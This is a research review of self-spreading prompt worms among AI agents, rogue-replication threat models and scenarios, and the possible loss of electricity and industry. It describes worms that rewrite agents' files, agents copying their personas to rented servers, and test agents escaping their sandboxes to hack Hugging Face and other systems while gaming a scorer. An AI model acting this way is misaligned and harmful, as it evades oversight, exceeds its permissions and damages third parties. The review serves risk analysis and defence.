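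Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed each infected agent meets five others per round, so at first each one infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per round for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents each round, the infected share settles at 95 to 97 per cent, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles at 37 to 58 per cent.

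The projection assumes five contacts per round, and the outcome depends heavily on that number. With one contact per round and half the infected agents cleaned, the outbreak dies out. The projection also assumes that every cleaned agent is immediately vulnerable again, though an owner who has just removed a worm might well change the settings that let it in. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where agents also have other messages to process and people may notice a strange request.

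Harnesses other than OpenClaw have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed harness that scans add-ons before installing them, and it succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials. In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported a similar worm of their own on three open-source harnesses, which they did not name. It spread through chains of three agents without anyone intervening after the first message, and in one chain it crossed from one harness to another.

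Zha and Wang conclude that the problem lies mainly in how people design agents, and much less in any particular model. Their evidence is thin, since they tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and do not report how many attempts they made for the chains. The results on OpenClaw suggest that design and model both matter.

### Agents that copy their own files

An agent might also set up new agents instead of infecting existing ones. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argues that this could happen without copying the model's weights. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of OpenClaw is free to download, and the model can stay on its developer's servers. An agent could therefore copy its text files to a rented server, install OpenClaw there and start a second agent with the same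 personality and aims. It would avoid the large file transfer at which many of Palisade's agents failed.

The author considers the technical steps trivial for current models, but a lasting population of such agents would also need money for servers and model access. They might use free hosting, a card number their owner had supplied, or income from odd jobs and scams.

Unlike the programs in Hintze's experiments, the files can also change quite freely and still work, so natural selection could favour the versions that spread best. *persona self replication experiment*, a follow-up from April 2026, moved an AI persona to other models by fine-tuning their weights. Fine-tuning is harder than copying text and requires a model whose weights someone can alter.

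The essay put the chance of serious harm from these replicators in 2026 at below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start themselves. The estimate was low partly because open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so most replicators would depend on a few companies that could cut them off. The essay compared the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are expensive but don't threaten civilisation. A later note credited AISI's RepliBench with describing the danger first.

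Some readers were more worried. One saw a 50% chance that such replicators would appear by the end of 2026, and expected large numbers of cheap, incompetent copies. This reader also warned that an incomplete clean-up would leave the copies that were hardest to remove, just as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave the most resistant bacteria.

Others doubted it would happen soon. One reader who ran an OpenClaw agent found that the best models were expensive and kept asking for permission. They expected the danger to become real once open-weight models matched the leading models of the day, perhaps in six to nine months. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests that open-weight models may already have reached that level, at least in hacking. Another reader thought websites' checks for automated users would stop most attempts, and that the failures would give defenders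 time to learn.

One reader hoped an early outbreak would alarm the public and suggested that good defences might even be undesirable at first. Someone else objected that an outbreak would lose its value as a warning if people had deliberately allowed it to happen.

### Damage to AI systems

An infected agent may keep following an outsider's instructions for as long as they stay in its files. In one version of ClawWorm, the agent fetched new instructions from a web page each time it started, so an attacker could change what all the infected agents did without infecting them again. Another version wasted processor time and paid model usage. Zha and Wang also showed that an infected agent with few permissions could get a more powerful one to run commands for the attacker.

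Data leaks are the best-documented harm. Zha and Wang had an infected agent send out its own instructions and the files in its workspace. Morris II exposed private data to the user's next correspondent but sent nothing back to the attacker, which made it less useful for theft. Prompt injection leaks that involve no self-copying have also affected commercial products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and GeminiJack, which affected Google's Gemini Enterprise that December. An attacker could set off the GeminiJack leak just by sharing a document or a calendar invitation.

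Stopping an outbreak could be disruptive too. The essay on personality self-replicators warns that companies may find it very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. A model developer or messaging service that could not tell them apart might have to cut off healthy agents along with infected ones. For a business that relied on its agents, losing them might do more harm than the infection.

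### Defences

Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's input text with its output and raises an alarm if it finds a copy. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless cases. A worm that changes its wording might be harder to catch this way. Zha and Wang generated texts that better kept their effect after a model summarised or paraphrased them.

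Written rules gave only some protection against ClawWorm. On the four models that Zhang and colleagues used to test defences, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time with no added rules, 55 per cent with general advice to be careful, and 37 per cent with rules telling the agent not to change its own files at an outsider's request. The worm's instructions ended up in the same file as the rules, and models often gave the two equal weight.

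Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the worm's harmful action but not its spread. Agents still saved the worm in 75 per cent of trials and passed it on in 70 per cent. An owner might therefore not notice that an agent was infecting others.

OpenClaw's sandbox setting stopped the worm completely. It runs the agent's tools in a sealed environment and discards changes to the agent's files when the session ends, so the worm cannot persist. Presumably it also discards changes that the owner wanted to keep. Zhang and colleagues reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw's developers before publication and recommend switching the sandbox on by default. They could read 82 configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the sandbox on. Many of those files were templates or backups, so they are a poor guide to what most owners do.

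Zha and Wang's defence tracks text from outsiders. It stops the agent from reloading a file that contains such text while the agent can still take risky actions, and it blocks those actions after the agent has read an outside message. They tested it on one harness, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They also prove that no worm can keep spreading through agents' files if the harness checks every relevant read and treats everything the model writes after reading outside text as suspect.

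That condition is hard to reconcile with useful work. An email assistant routinely reads messages from outsiders and then sends replies, which is the sequence the defence is meant to block. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued normally in their tests, but they have not yet published the detailed rules for deciding which replies to allow.

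## The scenario of a growing population of rogue AIs

In rogue replication, AI agents acquire computers and copy themselves outside any person's control. A rogue population would have to keep running far longer than the agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, pay for or steal its computers, and survive people's attempts to remove it.

### METR's threat model

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked on this idea since 2023. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI's ability to make money, buy computing power, and install and improve its own weights on new systems. The definition did not require the AI to be able to escape from its developer, because weights can leak or someone can steal them, and METR wanted a measure that would still limit the risk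 in that case.

In November 2024 three METR researchers, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, set out a full sequence of events in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*:

1. A capable model gets loose. The developer may publish the weights, a thief may take them, or the model may copy itself out.
2. The agents earn money, legally or through crime. If they took over 5 per cent of one existing fraud, in which criminals pose as a business contact by email, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
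3. They obtain computers. Data-centre chips are not the only source, since gaming cards make up roughly a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models.
4. They multiply, and the new copies earn money for further computers. The population might do the work of thousands of people, or even millions.
5. They survive attempts to shut them down, because no single site holds all of them.
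6. They do harm. The 2023 paper had already described two ways this could happen: people who want to cause damage would have more AI labour to do it with, and badly misaligned agents might cause damage on their own account.

Clymer and colleagues looked for a barrier that would reliably stop this sequence and found none. That is a fairly weak claim, since any of the steps could still fail and defenders would have time to respond while the population was small.

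METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than some others. One argument for this is that an agent able to run a criminal business, maintain its own servers and evade the police would be at least as worrying inside the company that built it, where it might have much more computing power and perhaps few controls. Less capable agents might replicate too, but it's hard to see how their fraud would lead to a global catastrophe.

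*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the threat more seriously, as a possible route to permanent loss of control, because developers could no longer monitor the copies or switch them off. If some copies earned more or were harder to detect, they would also replace the others.

The same survey cites an estimate that autonomous replication requires an AI to complete tasks that would take a person weeks. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that this task length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, models would reach 40-hour tasks, or one working week, around the end of 2026 and 80-hour tasks about four months later. The date when AIs could replicate autonomously depends on a rough guess about the threshold, and Palisade's agents managed the copying step well before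 reaching it.

### How many chips rogue AIs could get

A data-centre processor costs $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent that uses one around the clock must earn about $8,800 to $17,500 a year to keep running. Only earnings above that can pay for copies. An income of $300 million a year, which would fit METR's fraud estimate, pays for about 17,000 processors at the higher price. If the model is small, several agents can share a processor, so the population could be larger. But agents running the same frauds compete for the same victims, so earnings per agent should fall as they multiply.

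The main reply to METR's model is that governments and companies could keep rogue AIs from getting most of the chip supply. Governments could track shipments and stocks of advanced chips, much as they track nuclear material, and require chips to report their location. Cloud companies could check who their customers are. Even if the police can't prevent the frauds, they may be able to stop the agents from spending the money on computers. The agents would also find it harder to get chips over time, because new chips would be more tightly controlled than old ones.

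This seems right for most of the supply. But many powerful chips are already in homes, offices and small data centres where nobody tracks them, and a few countries with lax rules might be enough for a small population of rogue AIs. Police have rarely eliminated a hacker network completely, even with a lot of effort.

Both sides could be right, because rogue AIs might hold far less than 5 per cent of the world's AI chips and still be very difficult to wipe out. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm they could do with so few chips, given that companies and governments would have better models and many more chips to use against them. A small population might matter more during an agreed slowdown in AI development, since rogue AIs wouldn't be party to the agreement.

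### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very fast AI progress about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. A month later, Ånestrand (2025) published an alternative version, *AI 2027: Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which rogue AIs start to spread in mid-2026.

In this version, a company develops the first model capable of rogue replication in early 2026. The wave of rogue AIs begins about six months later, when somebody releases a sufficiently capable model with open weights. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send it out with a mission, some starting money and an instruction to replicate. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue AIs, of four kinds.

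| Aim | Share | Number in November 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | Most send part of their income to the people who launched them |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | States pay for them and use them for propaganda, spying and attacks on infrastructure |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | Aims range from helping people to spreading a message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Malicious or merely curious people start some of them |

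The money-making AIs dominate because they start with more resources and put everything into getting more. Defenders target the destructive AIs first, which keeps their share of the population low, but AIs from the other groups keep joining the destructive group. The destructive AIs attack power grids, ports and water plants. Most of these attacks fail because the AIs are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. Poorer countries suffer most from the attacks.

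The population reaches about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. Going from 100,000 to a million between November and April would take 3.3 doublings, or one every six weeks. The count includes AIs that people and governments launch as well as those that copy themselves, so this growth rate doesn't measure R. A comment apparently by Ånestrand, under the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027: Rogue Replication Timeline*, gives a limit of a few million at most, because a model as large as Agent-2 needs so much computing power. A reader thought the scenario underestimated how many human followers the AIs could recruit.

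Most of the growth in 2027 follows from China's theft of Agent-2 in February. Both superpowers then use the model for autonomous cyberwarfare. One cloud company notices that an unusually capable AI is renting its machines. The company could tell the authorities, but they would probably confiscate the equipment without compensation, so somebody at the company extracts the weights and sells them. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the older rogue AIs.

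A terrorist group uses a few leaked copies of Agent-2 to work on a new pathogen, with which it plans to hold millions of people to ransom. Laboratory work and outdated equipment slow the group down by several months. An engineered pandemic begins in August 2027, and Ånestrand leaves open whether it came from the terrorists or from careless research elsewhere.

Rogue replication plays a surprisingly small role in this part of the scenario. The destructive AIs of 2026 contact terrorist groups but aren't capable enough to help them with such weapons. The group that succeeds needs the weights of a better model and a small cluster of computers, and it could have got both even if no AI had copied itself. Replication mainly makes the leak more likely, because Agent-2 leaks while it is running on rented machines around the world. Keeping the weights secure would reduce this danger more than hunting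 down the rogue AIs.

Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain in October 2027 and builds Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly developing an aligned superintelligence and introducing secure hardware that rogue AIs can't use. Agent-5 eventually accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

### The forecast and the events of 2026

By December 2026, nobody had reported a population of rogue AIs anywhere near 100,000, or even one self-sustaining lineage, which is consistent with Anthropic's assessment that October. A few agents could exist undetected, but 100,000 committing fraud and attacking infrastructure would be difficult to miss. In Ånestrand's scenario, the whole world knows about them within months.

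Ånestrand was closer on ability. Palisade's results with Qwen models came out in May 2026, roughly when the scenario required such a model, but the expected wave of rogue AIs didn't follow. One reason may be that copying is much easier than earning a steady income and staying hidden. Criminals may also have little to gain by giving up control of AI agents, since someone who uses them for fraud can keep all the proceeds and stop the agents when the police get close.

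In the scenario, governments also set up teams during 2026 to hunt rogue AIs, whose numbers have already exploded by then. In reality, the first serious incidents came from AI companies' own tests.

### AI agents on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet through a flaw in a shared tool for installing software, and also used the tool to leave each other messages. They then broke into the model repository Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

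The agents did this to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a trick for getting the answers, and they spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept them. Most already had the right answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

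About 1,200 agents worked together outside their limits, as a rogue population might, but they hadn't multiplied. OpenAI had started every one of them as part of its test. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI says they took credentials and test data but does not describe them copying their weights to machines of their own. That left a single point of control. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers, and OpenAI ended the test runs. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had also deactivated the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted access to it. In terms of METR's sequence, the agents acted outside their limits without the model itself escaping.

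The incident is more worrying as evidence about detection. An agent first got onto the internet on 26 May, in an earlier training run. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days, but the people who later responded to an outage didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the shared tool in early July, which incidentally erased the message board, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. The security alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first access.

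Some of the agents also took on goals from one another, similar to the way a prompt worm spreads. After one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

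In one of these tests, a Claude model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware by installing them installed this one, and the package's code sent credentials back to Claude. Automated scanning led to the package's removal after about an hour, by which time it had run on "15 real systems", a figure Willison (2026) quotes.

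Those 15 systems had all downloaded the same uploaded package. It did not spread from any of them or install a model there, so R was zero. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreates reported incidents in simulation, classifies the Anthropic cases as containment failures. It looks for signs such as an agent reaching an outside machine, using a credential or resisting shutdown, none of which requires the agent to copy itself.

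### Stopping a population that has spread

The easiest measures are those taken before rogue AIs spread. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help AI companies protect their models' weights and the techniques behind them. This would slow the first step of METR's sequence, but only for closed models.

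Once the agents are loose, governments could try to cut off their money and computers. In Ånestrand's scenario, many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, and cloud companies must check their customers' identities thoroughly. The companies resist because rogue AIs are profitable customers, and agents as capable as Agent-2 get past most of the checks. Closing most data centres would work better but would cost the economy too much. The episode of the stolen Agent-2 weights suggests that compensating companies for the money they lose by reporting suspicious customers would be a cheaper improvement.

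Governments would also need to know what was attacking them. RAND, a US policy research organisation, ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that working out who or what was behind the attack was a key need. This would be even harder in a world like Ånestrand's, where a fifth of the rogue AIs work for states that want to hide their involvement.

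The most extreme case is an AI that has spread around the world, can function without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. For this case, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND publication, examines three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. None of these options would be close to justified against a population of AIs that mostly commits fraud.

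The first is electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines below, but the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time.

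It is very uncertain how much damage this would do to the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and the construction of large data centres may shield them well. The electricity grid is more exposed, so people might lose power and everything that depends on it while many of the AI's computers survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and notes that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could simply cut the power to those data centres.

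Shutting down the internet would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating, at least in principle. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.
- The operators of the internet's central address directory could switch it off. This looks easier, since 9 of the 12 operators are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need it.
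- Engineers could disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would always get through.

All of these would badly disrupt banking, emergency services, military communications and the control systems of power and water companies. Even complete success would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

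Fiction writers have explored the same problem. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Ånestrand's comparison of rogue-AI stories written in preparation for the Rogue Replication Timeline, summarises one in which governments try to lock down the internet. Companies that obey the law go offline, which causes a global recession, while most of the smaller networks keep running. The story isn't evidence, but Vermeer's analysis gives some reason to expect a similar result, because the internet has many redundant connections.

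The third option is to release competing software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Because the vermin would also replicate themselves, their makers would want a way to switch them off, but the rogue AI might find that switch and use it first. Without an off switch, the vermin might keep occupying the world's computers after the crisis had ended.

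He also considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. To win, it might need as much independence as its opponent, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could capture. Vermeer thinks competing software is more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has yet built either kind.

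## Loss of electricity and industry after a worm or a pandemic

The most likely way for a computer worm to kill large numbers of people is to stop the electricity supply. A severe pandemic could also stop it by keeping the people who run the grid away from work. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) examines both as causes of a loss of industry, in which electricity fails across a continent or the whole world and the industries that depend on it stop. Solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, or a deliberate shutdown to stop a rogue AI could have the same result.

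Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They worry that cities and governments would collapse and that the survivors might never rebuild them, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. If the collapse lasted long enough, a natural disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption could then kill everyone left.

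### How a worm could stop the grid

Grid operators monitor and control their equipment over computer networks, many of which have some connection to the internet. Malicious software can reach the control systems through that connection, even from another continent, or on an infected memory stick. Denkenberger and colleagues think a coordinated attack on many grids could conceivably stop industry worldwide.

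To cause a catastrophe after breaking in, a worm would have to shut down many grids at about the same time, because regions that still had power could send help and spare parts. It would also have to keep the power off for longer than people's reserves of water, fuel and food would last. Engineers can often restart an undamaged grid within hours or days, so the worst case is that the worm destroys equipment. Large transformers are the hardest to replace because manufacturers build most of them to order, which takes 12 to 24 months according to Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. In 2013 a sniper attack disabled 17 transformers at one Californian substation, and repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. If transformers failed across a continent, utilities would compete for replacements from factories that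 also need electricity.

Grids also differ in their equipment, so a fixed attack that works on one may fail on another. An adaptive worm like the one Guan and colleagues built might adjust to these differences, but nobody has shown that such a worm can operate the controls of a power station.

### How a pandemic could stop the grid

A virus does no damage to a power station. The harm comes through the staff, as the US government's Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis points out in *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure*. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a shortage of staff could turn into a lasting blackout:

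1. Workers stay away because they are ill, in quarantine or afraid, and some die.
2. Over several weeks there are small blackouts, because too few crews are available to repair storm damage.
3. Supply and demand for electricity drift apart until power stations shut down automatically.
4. Too few staff remain to restart them, and a large blackout follows.

Control-room operators are especially hard to cover for because they work close together, and one infection can put a whole shift into quarantine. Without good planning, a utility could run out of operators in a few weeks, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear plants need new fuel every 18 to 24 months, and refuelling brings hundreds of specialists together. France gets 65 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

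Governments could send soldiers to fill empty posts, but this would help only if the soldiers had the right skills and were willing to go. If the disease were deadly enough, it might even be rational for people to abandon industrial work that involves close contact. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* identifies absenteeism as the main problem for grid operators. How many employees a utility can lose before its critical functions fail is unknown, and the paper lists this as a question for future research.

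A worm and a pandemic could also combine. When a utility's office staff work from home during a pandemic, they connect to its systems from outside, which gives attackers more ways in. A utility with half its engineers absent would also take longer to repair damage from an attack that it could normally repair in a day.

### What fails after the power does

Once the power is off, the cause of the blackout matters less. Denkenberger and colleagues distinguish between tight dependencies, where one system fails within 24 hours of another, and loose ones, where the failure takes days or months. The timings in the table are approximate because they depend on the reserves each place keeps.

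| System | Why it fails | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and internet | Batteries run down, then generators run out of fuel | Hours to days |
| Water | Pumps and treatment plants stop, and water towers drain | About a day |
| Fuel | Wells, refineries and filling stations need electricity | Filling stations at once, though rationed stocks could last months |
| Transport | Lorries can't refuel, and firms can't contact their drivers | Days to weeks |
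| Food | Deliveries to cities stop, and later the stores run out | Days in cities, a few months overall |
| Grid repair | Factories can't make or deliver spare parts | Months to years |

UKERC, a British energy research centre, notes that many people don't realise their gas heating needs electricity to work.

These failures also make a grid that is still down after a month harder to restart than it was on the first day. Repair crews need phones, vehicles and parts, and many power stations need regular fuel deliveries. People, including the engineers, would start to leave a city without water or food.

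Data centres are among the first to be affected. They need constant power for their computers and cooling, and their generators need regular fuel deliveries. Mulhall and colleagues warn that operators without priority contracts may not get these deliveries. Data centres also need spare parts and skilled technicians. Most data centres already had trouble keeping critical staff before COVID-19. In one survey, more than 70 per cent of outages were related to human error, which becomes more likely when staff are tired and few. If data centres failed during a pandemic, people could no longer work from home, so more would have to risk infection or stop working.

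A long blackout would shut down most AI systems as well. A worm running on captured graphics processors would lose them once backup generators ran out of fuel, so rogue AIs trying to keep running would have a reason to leave the grid alone. This offers no protection against people who release a worm to cause destruction.

### Past worms and grid attacks

Denkenberger and colleagues cite Stuxnet and an outage in Ukraine as evidence that malicious software can destroy machinery and cut off power. Attempted attacks on the grid were already common at the time. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security responded to about 200 cyber incidents, 41 per cent of which involved the grid. The table lists these two cases alongside the best-known worms of 2017.

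| Event | What it disrupted | How far it fell short of a global failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant | It reached many other computers but is not known to have damaged equipment elsewhere |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | Engineers restored supply within about six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Power to part of Kyiv | The outage lasted about an hour |
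| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals | No grid failed, and a researcher triggered an off switch on the first day |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian organisations and multinational companies, at a cost of about $10 billion | No grid failed, and the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days |

WannaCry and NotPetya spread widely without anyone directing them, but they disabled ordinary computers without cutting the power. The attackers who cut the power in Ukraine had chosen their targets and prepared for months, and their software didn't spread from one country's grid to another's. Stuxnet came closest to combining self-directed spread with physical damage, since it spread by itself and destroyed machinery, but its makers designed it to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment.

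The attacks on Ukraine's grid also show how much recovery depends on healthy staff. In 2015 engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Manual switching can't fix a destroyed transformer, and a utility might not have enough engineers to send during a severe pandemic.

Later disruptions have also been far smaller than a loss of industry. Allianz Commercial (2026) reports that a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 affected more than 1,000 companies and millions of internet users. It also cites an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a major global cyberattack could cost $3.5 trillion over five years, which is less than 1 per cent of world economic output in that time. A worm that ended industrial civilisation would have to be many times worse than the attack in Lloyd's estimate.

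### Essential services during COVID-19

COVID-19 tested the first step of the pandemic route, and services mostly kept running. Mulhall and colleagues report that a third of US water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations. US meat processing fell by as much as 40 per cent, because people in those plants work close together and often have to shout over the noise, which helps the virus spread. Farms had a labour shortage of only 1.9 per cent and a fall in production of 2.6 per cent in 2020. Telecommunications outages caused by a lack of power were 69 per cent more common in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier.

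No country lost its grid for lack of staff during the COVID-19 pandemic, but power companies had to plan for the risk. All but two US nuclear sites had outages scheduled in 2020, according to Power Magazine's *COVID-19 Threatens Outages Scheduled at 97% of U.S. Nuclear Sites in 2020* (2020), and in March the industry asked the government to guarantee its workers protective equipment and access to the plants. Two years later, the Omicron variant kept large numbers of Australians off work. Itzwerth (2022), in *Omicron exposes critical infrastructure dependencies in Australia*, warned that people had noticed the effect on supply chains but not the risk to power, transport and the internet.

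Some earlier warnings look too pessimistic. CIDRAP News' *Report says pandemic will threaten coal, power supplies* (2008) described a University of Minnesota report which predicted that an influenza pandemic would probably break links in the coal supply chain and could severely endanger the power supply in most of the United States. COVID-19 did not have these effects, although the country also depended much less on coal by 2020.

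But COVID-19 was a weak test, because it killed a far smaller share of those infected than Ebola or Middle East respiratory syndrome does. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12 per cent, and by up to 25 per cent in the worst-affected districts. Relatively few people caught Ebola, and Mulhall and colleagues attribute most of the loss to fear. Liberian farms rely heavily on manual labour, so the same percentage wouldn't apply to a power company, but the loss suggests that many more people could stay at home than fall sick.

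### Food without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much less food farmers would grow after a worldwide loss of industry. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet. For each crop, they divided the world's farmland into small grid cells and related the yield in each cell to four things that depend on industry: nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They also allowed for temperature, moisture and soil. The model has the form

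ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where μ is the expected yield, the x's are the inputs and local conditions, and the β's are weights fitted to the data. Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, a given change in an input multiplies the yield by the same factor wherever it occurs. Moving irrigation from its highest to its lowest value, for example, cuts the expected corn yield by 40 per cent.

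The researchers then changed the inputs to match two phases of the catastrophe. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop and farmers have only leftover fertiliser, about 12 per cent of the normal amount, and a similarly small supply of pesticides. They can still use their machines because the world's diesel stocks would last a little over a year if used only for farming. From the second year, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out, and the only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle.

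| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but they do worse once the machines stop. Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In North America and Oceania, yields fall by about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent after that. In Europe and South America, the losses are about 25 per cent and then 44 per cent. Losses change little between the two phases in Asia and Africa, averaging about 32 per cent in Asia and 26 per cent in Africa. Some places lose up to 75 per cent.

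These figures are probably too low. The model leaves out modern crop varieties for lack of data, which Moersdorf and colleagues think makes the losses look smaller. It also leaves out a shortage of workers, so the outcome after a pandemic would be worse. And it predicts yields without machines from farms that already work without them. Those farmers have hand tools, trained animals and experience, which a wheat farmer in Kansas who lost his tractor would not have. The model can also treat a coincidence as an effect. For example, it predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent if farmers stopped using pesticides.

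Farmers now feed much of the corn and soybean crop to animals, so a 48 per cent fall in the harvest would not necessarily starve 48 per cent of people. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that even pre-industrial yields, about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare per year, could feed everyone. At that yield, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would give each of 8 billion people about 670 grams a day, or some 2,500 kilocalories. The claim is therefore plausible, but such a harvest would leave almost nothing for seed, spoilage or animal feed unless people planted more land.

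Moving the food is the harder problem. Many people live far from where it grows, and a harvest in Iowa is little use to New York without lorries or trains. Mulhall and colleagues cite research suggesting that a year without industry could bring famine even to the United States, which grows far more food than most countries.

### The cost-effectiveness estimate

Denkenberger and colleagues assessed whether preparing for a loss of industry is a good use of money by comparing it with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. They chose AGI safety because it received the most money from philanthropists concerned with existential risk, and they assumed it would already have $3 billion.

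They built two versions of the model. Model 1 relies mostly on Denkenberger's judgements and a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Model 2 uses Sandberg's judgements. These are the average inputs for a worldwide loss of industry:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss of industry, per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
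| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss which preparations would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Years for which preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost of preparations | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In Model 1, $30 million saves about 0.5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential. In Model 2, $50 million saves about 0.004 per cent. The full models use a range for most inputs and include smaller catastrophes in which a tenth of industry fails. A computer drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges and counted how often the preparations did more good per dollar than AGI safety.

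Whether an extra dollar does more good when spent on preparations than on AGI safety depends on how much people have already spent on preparations, because the most useful work comes first. The researchers assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. At the time, total direct spending was below $100,000, and the next dollar spent on preparations did more good than one spent on AGI safety in at least 99 per cent of the draws in both models. The figure was about 88 per cent for the 30 millionth dollar in Model 1 and about 50 per cent for the 50 millionth dollar in Model 2.

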